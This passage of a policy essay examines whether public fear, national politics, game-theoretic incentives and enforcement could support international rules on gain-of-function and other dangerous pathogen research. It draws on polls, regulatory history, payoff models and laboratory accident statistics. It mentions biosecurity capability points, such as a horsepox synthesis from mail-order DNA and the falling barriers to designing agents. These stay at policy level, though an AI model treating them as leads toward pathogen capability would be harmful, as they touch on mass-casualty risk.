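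In the April poll, 60 per cent of Democrats and 59 per cent of Republicans wanted to defund the research. In June, Rasmussen found that only 16 per cent of Democrats opposed funding it, compared with 44 per cent of Republicans. In the week before the June poll, Senator Rand Paul had accused Anthony Fauci, then the government's best-known infectious-disease official, over American funding of such work in Wuhan, and Rasmussen asked about Fauci in the same survey. The difference between the polls could come from the wording, the quarrel over Fauci or both. Either way, answers that differ this much within two months probably don't reflect firm opinions.

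Most people know little about gain-of-function research. In May 2026, after five years of public argument, Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2026) found that 15 per cent of likely voters were very familiar with it, while 55 per cent were not very or not at all familiar.

Many Americans also believe that a laboratory disaster has already happened, but this doesn't seem to have turned most of them against the research. In a YouGov poll at the start of June 2021, 59 per cent of Americans said that COVID-19 definitely or probably came from a laboratory in China. In Rasmussen and Hill-HarrisX polls within the next month, only about a third said that the government should not pay for such experiments or that the experiments should stop. The samples differ, and a person could blame the laboratory's safety practices without blaming the type of experiment. Still, one would expect the belief that a laboratory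 had just caused a pandemic to produce a solid majority against the research if any belief could.

Medical research in general is very popular. In an August 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, 94 per cent of Democrats and 86 per cent of Republicans favoured using taxpayers' money for medical research "to fight diseases and improve public health" (American Association for Cancer Research, *Voters’ Attitudes About Federal Funding for Cancer Research*, 2025). Campaigners who want to restrict an experiment therefore have to persuade the public that it is dangerous before its defenders win support for it as medical research.

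### The rest of the world

Very few surveys on this research have been done outside the United States. One online survey covered 552 adults, about half in Australia and half in the United States, after excluding people whose jobs might bias them. Before reading any explanation, 77 per cent had not heard of dual-use research of concern, and 64 per cent either found it unacceptable or were unsure. Two-thirds kept their view after the researchers gave them more information. The 64 per cent figure may overstate opposition because it includes people who were unsure.

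Larger surveys have asked about related subjects. For *Engineering biology public trust survey findings*, the British science ministry surveyed 3,000 adults in August 2024 about uses of biology in medicine, farming, fuels, materials and waste. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* surveyed 71,922 people and found that in most countries most people trust scientists and want them to be more involved in policymaking. This trust could count against premise 1, since people who trust scientists may be content to let them decide which experiments are safe. There seems to be no comparable poll on dangerous pathogen research from China, India or Russia.

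Premise 1 is thus almost certainly true of disasters but unproven for research. Americans have not shown a stable majority against gain-of-function work, and there is no evidence from most of the world. Optimists could fairly reply that the American pollsters asked whether to fund the research or stop it, whereas an international regime would mostly require reporting, better containment and independent review. Such measures would probably be much more popular than a ban, because they wouldn't require anyone to give up a cure, but none of these polls tested them.

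### Why a majority can lose to a dozen laboratories

Premise 2 would be doubtful even if the public were united. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to get what all their members want. Campaigning takes time and money, but the benefits go to everyone, including people who don't campaign, so most people leave it to others. A small group has less of this problem if each member stands to gain or lose a lot.

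Hardly anyone will write to a legislator to support a new rule on the riskiest gain-of-function research. The rule would slightly reduce a voter's already small chance of dying in a pandemic, and the voter would never find out whether it made a difference. The people who do the research have more at stake, because the rule may end a grant or a career. They work in perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide, Michael Imperiale, a virologist who sat on the US government's biosecurity advisory board, told Undark.

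Scientists also have knowledge that officials need, so governments would consult them even if they never lobbied. *The Increasing Global Biosecurity Threat* (2025), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, shares Chan's objection that scientists largely judge their own work. This is a conflict of interest, although these researchers would also be among the first people infected if a pathogen escaped.

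Public attention tends not to last either. In 1972 Anthony Downs (not the George Downs of the debate on treaty compliance) described the "issue-attention cycle". A dramatic event alarms people and they demand a solution, then they learn what it would cost and gradually turn to something else. Because the rules govern their daily work, universities and funding agencies are still involved when officials settle the definitions and exemptions, by which time most of the public has stopped watching.

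### Cambridge, 1976–77

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, public alarm did produce a lasting rule. Scientists had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some feared it might create a new disease. Harvard planned a laboratory for experiments at what was then the second-highest containment level. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings in the summer of 1976, and the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to pause the riskier experiments for three months. It later extended the pause.

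The council then handed the question to a review board of residents who did not do this research. They spent months hearing scientists from both sides. In January 1977 they recommended that the experiments go ahead, with more safeguards than the federal guidelines required, and the council put this into law the following month. The ordinance banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment and covered everyone in the city, not only institutions that took federal research money. Research continued in Cambridge, which later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

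Several things made Cambridge an easy case. The people at risk lived a short walk from the laboratory, and their council had authority over it. Harvard's scientists, who had the most at stake, disagreed in public. The residents also spent most of their effort deciding on what terms the research could proceed, which is easier to agree on than whether it should be done at all.

Congress had none of these advantages. Its members introduced more than a dozen bills in the late 1970s to regulate recombinant DNA nationally, and scientists organised to oppose the bills. The experiments went on without the feared accidents, the alarm subsided, and none of the bills became law. The local rule survived because the council had passed it within about eight months of the first hearing, before the alarm subsided.

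### From the bird-flu papers to the funding pause

The modern American dispute began in 2011 with two studies of H5N1 bird flu. At the time, about 60 per cent of people with a confirmed infection died, but the virus rarely passed from one person to another. Two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered the virus in ways that might have let it spread among people. The government's advisory board, on which Imperiale sat, first recommended publishing the papers with some details removed. In early 2012 it heard from senior officials, including Fauci, whose office had paid for the research and who argued for full publication. The board then voted to publish both papers. The government also issued rules on dual-use research that year, but the public had little part in any of this.

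A run of accidents in 2014 changed the politics of laboratory safety. In June, dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to anthrax. On 1 July, vials of smallpox virus turned up in an unsecured NIH storeroom, and news followed that the CDC had shipped a dangerous influenza virus by mistake. That July, Lipsitch and about 20 others, mostly academics, met near Harvard to discuss laboratory safety. Some wanted a moratorium, but the group settled on requesting a formal assessment of risks and benefits, and hundreds of scientists signed their statement. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist who took part, told Undark that there was a "huge luck element" in the attention they received.

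The Columbia virologist Vincent Racaniello helped to launch a rival statement, Scientists for Science, which expressed confidence in existing safety standards and also gathered hundreds of signatures. In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses while it assessed the risks. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials sent 14 institutions 18 letters naming the projects they thought the pause covered.

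Two small groups of experts had been arguing, and a series of embarrassing accidents gave one of them its chance, so the result is hard to call a victory for public opinion. It partly supports the optimists, because it suggests that rules don't require mass opposition. A few dozen committed specialists may be enough if they have a modest demand ready when an accident makes the news.

### The 2017 review system and the 2025 order

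The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced it with case-by-case review. A committee of anonymous members would weigh the risks and benefits of proposals to create or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. The White House had addressed its guidance to federal agencies generally, but only HHS set up such a process. The process did not cover the private sector, which does about a quarter of American research on human pathogens, according to a 2023 estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific.

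The public could see very little of the new system. HHS did not publish the committee's assessments or say how many proposals researchers had withdrawn after referral, and the web page that once listed approved projects went offline. HHS argued that confidentiality allowed candid criticism. In 2026 GAO recommended that HHS share key information about its risk reviews, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. Roughly as Downs's cycle would predict, alarm produced a visible pause, and the less visible system that replaced it left the decisions with specialists.

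COVID-19 brought the public back into the debate. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy that merged the two review systems and was due to take effect a year later. In May 2025, before the policy had a record to judge, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, in other countries of concern and in countries without adequate oversight. Within the United States, it only suspended federally funded research of this kind until a new policy was ready. Renz (2026), who wants a complete ban, criticizes this in *Gain-of-Function Is Back*. Officials had 120 days to write the new policy but took almost 15 months, publishing it in July 2026.

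In three successive Congresses, members introduced bills to ban or suspend federal funding for dangerous research, but none of those described by the Congressional Research Service had become law by March 2025. Presidents made the main changes by attaching conditions to funding, which they can introduce quickly and their successors can withdraw just as quickly.

The case of "mirror life" suggests that governments can restrict dangerous research much more easily before laboratories, grants and careers depend on it. A mirror organism would be a living cell built from mirror-image versions of the molecules found in nature, and it might evade immune systems. Nobody has made one. Scientists published a warning in *Science* in 2024, and less than two years later the July 2026 policy prohibited federally funded attempts to create one. Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who writes for the campaign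 group Biosafety Now, contrasts this with some 15 years of dispute over enhanced viruses, and thinks the difference is that no powerful institutions supported mirror life. The comparison is imperfect, because some of the scientists closest to mirror-life research raised the alarm themselves.

### When fear stops useful work

Many virologists think governments have responded to public fear too readily. After the 2014 pause, officials and universities also delayed influenza projects that later turned out to be low-risk. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins had all his laboratory work on ordinary seasonal influenza put on hold, and suspects that reviewers mistook it for something dangerous. In 2017 biosafety officers at the University of Pittsburgh brought police to Seema Lakdawala's laboratory to confiscate deliberately weakened bird-flu viruses. She hired a lawyer, and says the university eventually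 accepted that the viruses were harmless. The university says it followed all proper protocols. Lakdawala now avoids such experiments.

Slow reviews could also stop a project. One team had found a part of the COVID-19 virus that tended to mutate as the virus spread, and in February 2022 it applied for NIH money to study why those mutations helped the virus. The team argued that the work needed no special review because it used a weakened virus, but NIH disagreed. The researchers submitted their documents in January 2024 and learned in July that the committee had rejected the project, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. Imperiale, who looked at the case for Undark, could not say without more information whether the work deserved special scrutiny, but he was sure that the process had taken too long.

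Part of the difficulty is that researchers can't always predict whether an experiment will make a pathogen stronger or weaker, according to analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They argue that rules aimed at experiments that strengthen pathogens will also catch some that weaken them, which may delay public health work without improving safety. After the July 2026 policy came out, infectious-disease specialists similarly warned in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that it could leave the country less ready for outbreaks.

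Wain-Hobson replies that defenders of the research keep treating its small dangerous part and its large harmless part as one, and challenges them to name a case where the dangerous part helped to develop a drug, vaccine or test. This is a strong objection to citing insulin, which drug makers produce with altered bacteria, as a reason to enhance bird flu. But it doesn't address the case of Pekosz, whose work was harmless and stopped anyway. In these cases, loose definitions and slow reviews have delayed particular laboratories by months or years. No one seems to have tried to measure how much protection the public lost as a result.

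Overreaction also weakens future rules. When officials stop a harmless project, they give researchers another reason to resist the next proposal, even one for modest precautions that most of them would otherwise accept.

### What partisanship does to the rules

Until 2020 the debate over gain-of-function research was mainly among scientists. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes how the argument over the origin of COVID-19 then pushed it into the culture wars. In 2023, according to YouGov, 53 per cent of Democrats and 85 per cent of Republicans believed that the virus came from a Chinese laboratory. By May 2025, in a poll of 1,660 adults that Mahoning Matters reported, the figures were 40 and 81 per cent, so the gap between the parties had grown from 32 points to 41. Rutgers' *Americans Largely Disapprove of Attacks on Science and Medicine, Survey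 Finds* reports that the share of Americans with high trust in scientists fell from 58 per cent in 2020 to 36 per cent in 2025, and from 54 to 26 per cent among Republicans.

Each party may come to treat the other's safety rules as an attack on its own side. A Democrat who hears "gain-of-function" as an accusation against Fauci may oppose a sensible precaution, and a Republican who distrusts the reviewers may not be satisfied by any review. Changing rules also make it hard for laboratories to plan. A doctoral student who began federally funded work of this kind in 2023 would have been subject to the 2017 system, the 2025 suspension and the 2026 policy, possibly before finishing a thesis.

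So far, though, partisanship has affected how long the rules last more than whether they become stricter or looser. Biden's 2024 policy was stricter than the one before it, and Trump's order was stricter still. A bill to set up an independent board that could block risky federal research passed a Senate committee in 2024 with votes from both parties. *Preparing Now for the Next Deadly Pandemic* (Moffit and Redfield, July 2026) praises the Republican Rand Paul and the Democrat Gary Peters for jointly sponsoring a bill to reduce the danger of a pandemic. A law of this sort would be harder to undo than an executive order.

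Premise 2 is therefore the weaker of the two. The American government has acted in bursts, usually after an accident or a scandal, and mostly through temporary measures that specialists later redesign. Cambridge did better because its residents could impose binding rules on the laboratory next door. Almost all of this evidence comes from one rich democracy, so it is of little use for predicting how a government without competitive elections would respond.

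Even a government that followed public opinion perfectly would answer only to its own citizens, while a pandemic would also kill people in other countries, who had no vote on the experiment. The bioethicist Nir Eyal, the Tanzanian doctor Melkizedeck Leshabari and the Bangladeshi public health scholar Malabika Sarker raised this problem in an opinion piece summarised in Rutgers CPLB's *An article and funding on “Dual-use research and research using enhanced pathogens”* (2024). They argue that people from many nations, and from outside virology, should help shape the rules for research that could start a pandemic. At present, a Tanzanian who objects to an experiment in Wisconsin or Wuhan can only hope that the Tanzanian government will raise it with the American or Chinese government.

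## Whether a shared interest in avoiding disaster is enough for cooperation

Even if all governments took up their citizens' fear of an accidental pandemic and felt it equally, they could still fail to prevent one, because each also cares about what its laboratories might discover. Whether they cooperate depends on what each gains or loses by keeping a rule, both when the others keep it and when they don't. Shared fear is therefore not enough to support the optimists' premise 3, that states which share it can agree on common rules.

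### Two states and one risky line of research

Game theorists set out such situations as tables of payoffs. Imagine that states A and B must each decide whether to restrain a risky line of research or let it proceed. The figures are invented and the units are arbitrary:

- A state that proceeds gains 4 from the research.
- A state that restrains while the other proceeds loses 4, because its scientists and companies fall behind.
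- A pandemic costs each state 1,000, wherever it starts.
- Each state that proceeds adds the same small chance of a pandemic.

If both governments put that chance at 0.3 per cent, each expects to lose 3 for every state that proceeds. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| Chance of 0.3% | B restrains | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −7, 1 |
| **A proceeds** | 1, −7 | −2, −2 |

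This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If B holds back, A gets 1 by proceeding and 0 by holding back. If B proceeds, A gets −2 by proceeding and −7 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both proceed and get −2, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both held back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each state gains by breaking the promise.

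Now suppose new evidence persuades both governments that the chance is 0.6 per cent.

| Chance of 0.6% | B restrains | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −10, −2 |
| **A proceeds** | −2, −10 | −8, −8 |

This is a coordination game, in which each state wants to comply if the other does. If B holds back, A now loses by proceeding. If B proceeds, A still prefers to proceed, since holding back would leave it exposed to the risk and behind B. The states could get stuck in the bad outcome where both proceed, but an agreement to stop would need no penalties. Each government would only need good evidence that the other was keeping its word.

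Only the governments' belief about the danger changed between the two tables. With these figures, if they put the chance of disaster below 0.2 per cent, both prefer that both proceed, so they have nothing to agree on. Between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent they face a prisoner's dilemma, and between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent a coordination game. Above 0.8 per cent, each would hold back whatever the other did, even without a treaty.

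The two governments may also disagree about the chance of a pandemic. Suppose A believes it is 0.6 per cent and B believes it is 0.1 per cent. B then expects to gain by proceeding, whatever A does. A expects B to proceed and does so too, because by its own estimate it would lose 8 if both proceed and 10 if it alone holds back. Both end up running the risk, even though each would lose 1,000 in a pandemic. Experts disagree at least this much about gain-of-function research, so governments that both fear a pandemic may not both want rules.

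### When safety depends on the least careful state

In a weakest-link problem, the least careful participant determines how safe everyone is. Suppose that taking precautions lowers a state's payoff by 2, and that two states each gain a benefit of 5 only if both take them.

| | B careful | B careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | −2, 0 |
| **A careless** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

A state benefits from taking precautions if the other state takes them too, as in a coordination game. But one careless state wastes everyone else's effort, and this problem gets worse as the number of states grows. With two states, state A should take precautions if it thinks state B is more than 40 per cent likely to do the same. With 20 states, roughly the number that run level 4 laboratories, each would need to think that each of the other 19 was about 95 per cent likely to take them.

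Eradicating a disease is the standard example of a goal that every country must meet for any to be safe, because one country where polio still circulates can reinfect the rest. Such problems give every country a reason to help weak states become stable and competent, as the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) notes in *Why Cooperate?*, his review of a book by the economist Scott Barrett.

Laboratory accidents mostly don't fit the weakest-link pattern. Each laboratory adds to the total chance of a pandemic, so a careless one raises the risk but doesn't cancel the precautions that others take. The pattern fits best when one laboratory is far more dangerous than all the rest or holds a virus that no longer exists in nature.

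### Nobody gains from an accident

Governments have a selfish reason to require some laboratory precautions even without a treaty, because an accident brings a state no benefit and often harms its own people first. Skipping a precaution can make an experiment cheaper or faster, but it doesn't give the state anything like the weapon it would gain by secretly violating an arms ban.

They may not require enough, though, because each government counts mainly the harm to its own country. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an experiment has one chance in 10,000 of causing a pandemic that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected cost is $1 billion. A country that would bear 4 per cent of the damage expects to lose $40 million, so it will go ahead if the research is worth $100 million to it, even though the expected cost to the world is ten times that.

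In *What do historical statistics teach us about the accidental release of pandemic bioweapons?* (2020), Carl Shulman argued that a state developing the worst biological weapons would be acting against its own interests, because an accident could start a pandemic. He started from the accident record of ordinary laboratories. Level 3 laboratories at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003, or about one per 100 full-time workers a year. He also cited estimates that a worker infected with a new, transmissible influenza virus would have a 5 to 60 per cent chance of starting a global outbreak. Together, these figures imply that each worker would have a 0.05 to 0.6 per cent chance of starting a pandemic each year. A programme that employed 100 people on such a virus for 20 years would have about a 63 per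 cent chance of starting a pandemic at the low end of that range, and would be almost certain to at the high end.

Shulman thinks deliberate use is much less likely, because a state that released an uncontrollable plague would also kill its own people. As an upper limit on the rate of such use, he takes the rate at which nuclear powers have used their weapons, which he puts at less than once in centuries for each power. A government with such a programme would therefore be "endangering itself much more than it could help itself".

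Emma Curran and the bioethicist Nir Eyal make a related case in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024). They add that these weapons would not deter an enemy, since nobody would believe a threat to release something that would spread back and kill the leaders who released it, so rivals would have no reason to build the same weapon. Curran and Eyal propose that international organisations and national agencies simply explain this to every government.

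The argument is persuasive about weapons that nobody can control, but the accident figures behind it are uncertain. Shulman also quotes data on American level 3 laboratories working with the most dangerous listed organisms, which recorded four infections in roughly 2,000 laboratory-years. That implies a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year if the organism were a new influenza virus. If the programme of 100 people occupied ten laboratories, its chance of starting a pandemic over 20 years would be about 2 to 18 per cent. Both calculations rest on a handful of infections, and a government that wanted the programme could choose the one that gave the lower risk.

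Shulman does not expect self-interest to be enough either. The Soviet weapons programme tried to make contagious agents despite that interest, including a smallpox virus that vaccines would not stop. He thinks earlier programmes produced hardly any pandemic weapons because they lacked the technology rather than the motive, and that a future programme like the Soviet one would pursue such weapons. He therefore sees more value in political efforts to verify that no state is pursuing them. Curran and Eyal also consider that a state that had secretly vaccinated its own people might gain from a pandemic that weakened everyone else.

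Even if self-interest did rule out such weapons, it would not settle what happens to civilian research. It would rule out the weapons because they carry great risk for almost no benefit, whereas civilian virology can give a government a better vaccine, a scientific discovery or at least some prestige. Shulman himself remarks that laboratories studying potential pandemic viruses have not adopted safety standards in proportion to the extra danger. More usefully for civilian laboratories, he concludes that better safety technology would reduce accidents everywhere. Independent researchers could develop it, and even a secret programme would have reason to adopt it.

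### Four hundred students and a collective loss

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether people cooperate when they all stand to lose from the same disaster. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into groups of ten. Each student received 20 poker chips and could keep each one or put it into a common pool. Ten chips were worth €0.10 each to a student who kept them, and the other ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each of the ten members. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

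The students could not talk freely, but each proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution before paying. Neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding. After five practice rounds with different partners, each group played once for real money, and the players remained anonymous.

An equal share was 15 chips, which cost a student €6. Anyone who kept those chips while the other nine paid their shares would save €6 but trigger the €15 loss. Paying was therefore in each student's own interest as long as the others paid, which makes this a coordination game. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold was 150, 18 reached it. In each of the two groups that failed, one student had paid much less than he or she had pledged. Ten of these 20 groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten succeeded.

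The other 20 groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips. A computerised wheel picked the exact number after everyone had paid. Each chip above 100 reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. Including the usual €0.05, each of these chips was worth €0.20 to every member and €2 to the group. But the group had only 100 cheap chips, so going beyond 100 meant giving up chips worth €1 each. The student who paid an extra chip lost €0.80 even though the group gained, so the students again faced a prisoner's dilemma.

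Groups that did not know the threshold set higher targets than groups that did, but contributed less. Their average target was about 167 chips, and their average contribution was below 80. Most of their students broke their pledges, whereas 98 per cent of students who knew the threshold kept theirs. All 20 groups suffered the loss. Before the wheel turned, the loss was already certain for 16 of them and at least 80 per cent likely for the other four.

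Barrett explains in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that a treaty hardly needs sanctions when everyone knows where the threshold for catastrophe is and avoiding it is well worth the cost. Anyone who cheats brings on the catastrophe and suffers from it too.

### Which condition laboratory research resembles

Laboratory research has no known threshold, like the 150 chips, that separates safety from disaster. Each risky experiment adds a little to the chance of a pandemic, so each government can reason that stopping its own experiments would make hardly any difference. Its position is much closer to that of a student who didn't know the threshold and was deciding whether to give up one more chip.

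Uncertainty about the size of the loss may be less of an obstacle. Students cooperated just as well when they didn't know exactly how much they would lose, so governments may not need to agree on how many people a pandemic would kill. But the experiment supports this only weakly, because the largest possible loss was just twice the smallest, while estimates of pandemic deaths can differ a thousandfold.

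Groups can sometimes cooperate to avoid a disaster without knowing the threshold that triggers it. In theory, they should succeed while the uncertainty is small and fail once it passes a certain size, according to *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2014). A later paper, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, cites evidence that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none at all. Negotiators would therefore do better to start by banning acts that governments agree are disastrous and can define sharply, such as creating a mirror organism, than by limiting the world's total amount of risky virology.

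These results may not apply to governments. Barrett (2015) pointed out in *Avoiding dangerous climate change is possible* that earlier experiments of this type had six players rather than 192 countries, and that a real catastrophe would cost each player more than €40. Larger numbers probably make cooperation harder. So does secrecy, because a government can hide an experiment, whereas the computer counted every chip. On the other hand, the students were strangers who played for real only once, while governments deal with each other for decades and can reward or punish one another over trade, aid and other matters. The success rates therefore shouldn't be used as forecasts for treaties. The students' reason for behaving as they did still applies, though, because a government also has less reason to contribute when doing so barely changes the odds.

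Premise 3 is therefore true only under certain conditions. States that fear the same disaster can probably agree to prevent it when each believes that breaking the agreement would put itself in serious danger. States don't believe this about most pathogen research, so an agreement would have to give them another reason to comply.

### Agreements to refrain

Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) is about what it takes to supply goods that benefit every country. One chapter covers what he calls mutual restraint, where countries supply the good by not doing something. His examples include bans on nuclear tests and on biotechnology research, listed in a table that the research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduces. Refraining costs no public money, so countries don't have to argue over who pays, but Barrett considers such agreements hard to enforce. Common technical standards are easier, because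 countries want to adopt them once enough others have.

Informal norms can also restrain states. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even against enemies that had none. AI Impacts, following Barrett, attributes this to a taboo. A government that broke it would badly damage its reputation and might end the taboo for everyone. But a forbidden experiment, unlike a nuclear strike, might never be discovered, so a taboo on research would have to depend much more on what scientists themselves think is acceptable.

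A treaty can also change countries' incentives. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Once enough countries had joined, the others lost more by staying out than they saved. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, by contrast, limited the emissions of only 38 wealthy countries, so more than 150 others could benefit without limiting their own.

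The same method would work on the two states in the dilemma above. If proceeding cost each state a further 2 in lost trade or research funding, a state that proceeded alone would end up with −1 instead of 1. Each would then show restraint as long as the other did. The penalty only has to outweigh the small advantage of cheating, so it can be smaller than the harm of a pandemic.

Anomaly thinks Barrett's explanation of the Montreal Protocol is incomplete. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer had cheap substitutes, while replacing fossil fuels was expensive. This suggests that governments will find it easiest to restrict a laboratory experiment when researchers can answer the same question with a safer one.

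Anomaly also criticises Barrett for treating bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as goods for the whole world. He argues that many people have no informed opinion on these techniques, and that predictions of danger may turn out to be wrong. A global public good, such as preventing a pandemic, should be something that people recognise as beneficial whatever their moral views. A ban on a disputed experiment does not meet that standard.

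### When the most optimistic decides

Harmful projects can go ahead too often even when everyone wants only what is best for the world. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how this happens when several people or states can each act alone. They judge the project separately and all make honest mistakes, and the project happens if just one of them overestimates its value. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

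If each of N independent teams has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful experiment worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^N.

Suppose an experiment would cause 100 more deaths than it prevented. Each team estimates the net effect, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 lives. Each team has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the experiment would save lives on balance.

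| Teams able to run the experiment | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 12 | 87% |
| 20 | 97% |

Imperiale thought that about 12 laboratories were doing the riskiest gain-of-function work. If those 12 teams voted and kept to the result, the chance that a majority would back the harmful experiment would be about 0.1 per cent. That figure holds only if their mistakes are independent. Virologists who trained together and read the same journals may make the same mistakes, in which case a vote would help less. Shared mistakes would also make it less likely that a lone team went ahead against the rest.

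Without a vote, each team can correct for the unilateralist's curse by imagining that it is the only one in favour and asking why. The most likely explanation would be that it had overestimated the benefit. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when four teams could act, each should proceed only if the apparent benefit exceeds the typical error in its estimate. They doubt that people can usually do such calculations, and suggest simpler norms, such as holding a vote or deferring to existing law.

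National law can't solve the problem between countries, because if each government decides for itself whether to permit an experiment, the one with the most favourable view of it is the most likely to allow it. Scientists have sometimes coordinated directly. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed on safety guidelines.

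The obvious objection is that progress often depends on people who ignore the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle, and cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes that concession as a reason to reject the principle. But people who defied the majority and succeeded may be easier to remember than those who did harm. The objection is also weaker for research that could start a pandemic, because scientists can usually run a postponed experiment later, but nobody can undo the global spread of a virus.

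Treaties face a similar bias when any one party can block them. Suppose a safety rule would on balance save 100 lives, and 20 governments assess it with the same typical error as the teams above. If the rule needs unanimous consent, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one government will mistakenly reject it. Negotiators who insist on consensus will therefore lose many good rules, even when every government is sincere, unless the governments in favour can go ahead without the rest.

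## The argument that worldwide enforcement is impossible

If governments did agree on a rule, they would still have to enforce it, which is the optimists' premise 4. The British cosmologist Martin Rees thinks they could not do so worldwide. Project Syndicate's *The Biomedicine Threat* gives his view that effective enforcement on that scale will be virtually impossible, and he explained his reasons most fully in an interview with the Academy of Achievement, an American educational organisation. His argument runs roughly like this:

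1. The equipment is modest and has many harmless uses. University and company laboratories already own it, whereas a nuclear weapon needs conspicuous, special-purpose plant.
2. The skills are widespread. Far more countries do this research than at the time of the Asilomar conference in 1975.
3. Commercial pressure is strong. In 1975 there was no biotechnology industry.
4. Governments will therefore enforce rules on this research worldwide no better than they enforce drug or tax laws.
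5. So whatever can be done "will be done somewhere by someone".

Rees doubts that anyone can eliminate the risk, but he still supports efforts to reduce it. In the interview he wants people to work hard at this, including through surveillance, and in *Visions of the technological future* (2020) he asks for firm legal guidelines and political cooperation. Citing him to show that a regime isn't worth having therefore overstates his position.

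### Doing it once and doing it often

Much of Rees's worry is about deliberate misuse by a single person. His conclusion is as alarming as it sounds in that case, because one release can start a pandemic. The risk of accidents also depends on how often people do the work. If ten equally careful laboratories run a risky line of experiments and a rule persuades eight of them to stop, the yearly chance of an escape falls by about four-fifths, even though somebody is still doing the work somewhere.

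Published results are an exception. Once one team publishes a method for making a virus spread more easily, every other team can read it, so a single team can defeat a rule meant to keep the method secret.

Legitimate researchers are also easier to find than people planning an attack. They apply for grants, hire students and publish, and an experiment they can never mention does little for their careers. This is less true of a company that guards its results as trade secrets, and not true at all of a secret military laboratory.

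### What drug and tax laws achieve

Drug and tax laws change what most people do, even though some people everywhere break them. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that American alcohol consumption fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level when Prohibition began in 1920, then rose to 60 to 70 per cent over the next several years. Rees could point to the recovery as evidence that suppliers learn to get round a ban. But Americans were still drinking about a third less than before Prohibition, even though it was one of the most widely flouted laws in their history.

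Tax enforcement works best when someone other than the taxpayer reports the income. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans voluntarily pay about 85 per cent of their taxes on time. They misreport only about 1 per cent of their wages, because employers report wages to the tax authority and withhold the tax. They misreport about 55 per cent of the income that nobody else reports.

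Rees's claim is about global enforcement. Tax authorities used to do very badly at this because rich people could hide money in foreign banks. More than 100 countries now automatically exchange information about foreign account holders. The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that this had cut offshore evasion to about a third of its previous level in less than ten years. Global tax enforcement is therefore no longer hopeless, though plenty of evasion remains.

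Pandemic research should also be easier to police than drug dealing in one respect, because far fewer people can do it. A drug dealer needs a supplier and customers, and there are millions of both. Enhancing a pandemic virus takes a sample of the virus, trained virologists, usually laboratory animals, and the money to pay for them. *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) (Stiefel, Essix et al., 2025), cites reports that al-Qaeda had the resources for a biological weapons programme but lacked the knowledge, and had to look for people who had it.

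These barriers are falling, however. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had synthesized horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA that cost roughly $100,000. Rees infers that somebody could do the same with smallpox. Stiefel and colleagues think a malicious person could now design a new deadly agent on a home computer, but would still have to make and test it. The comparison with drugs is therefore too pessimistic today about the most dangerous experiments, which perhaps a dozen laboratories can run, but it may become more accurate as that number grows.

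### Why a forbidden experiment can look like a permitted one

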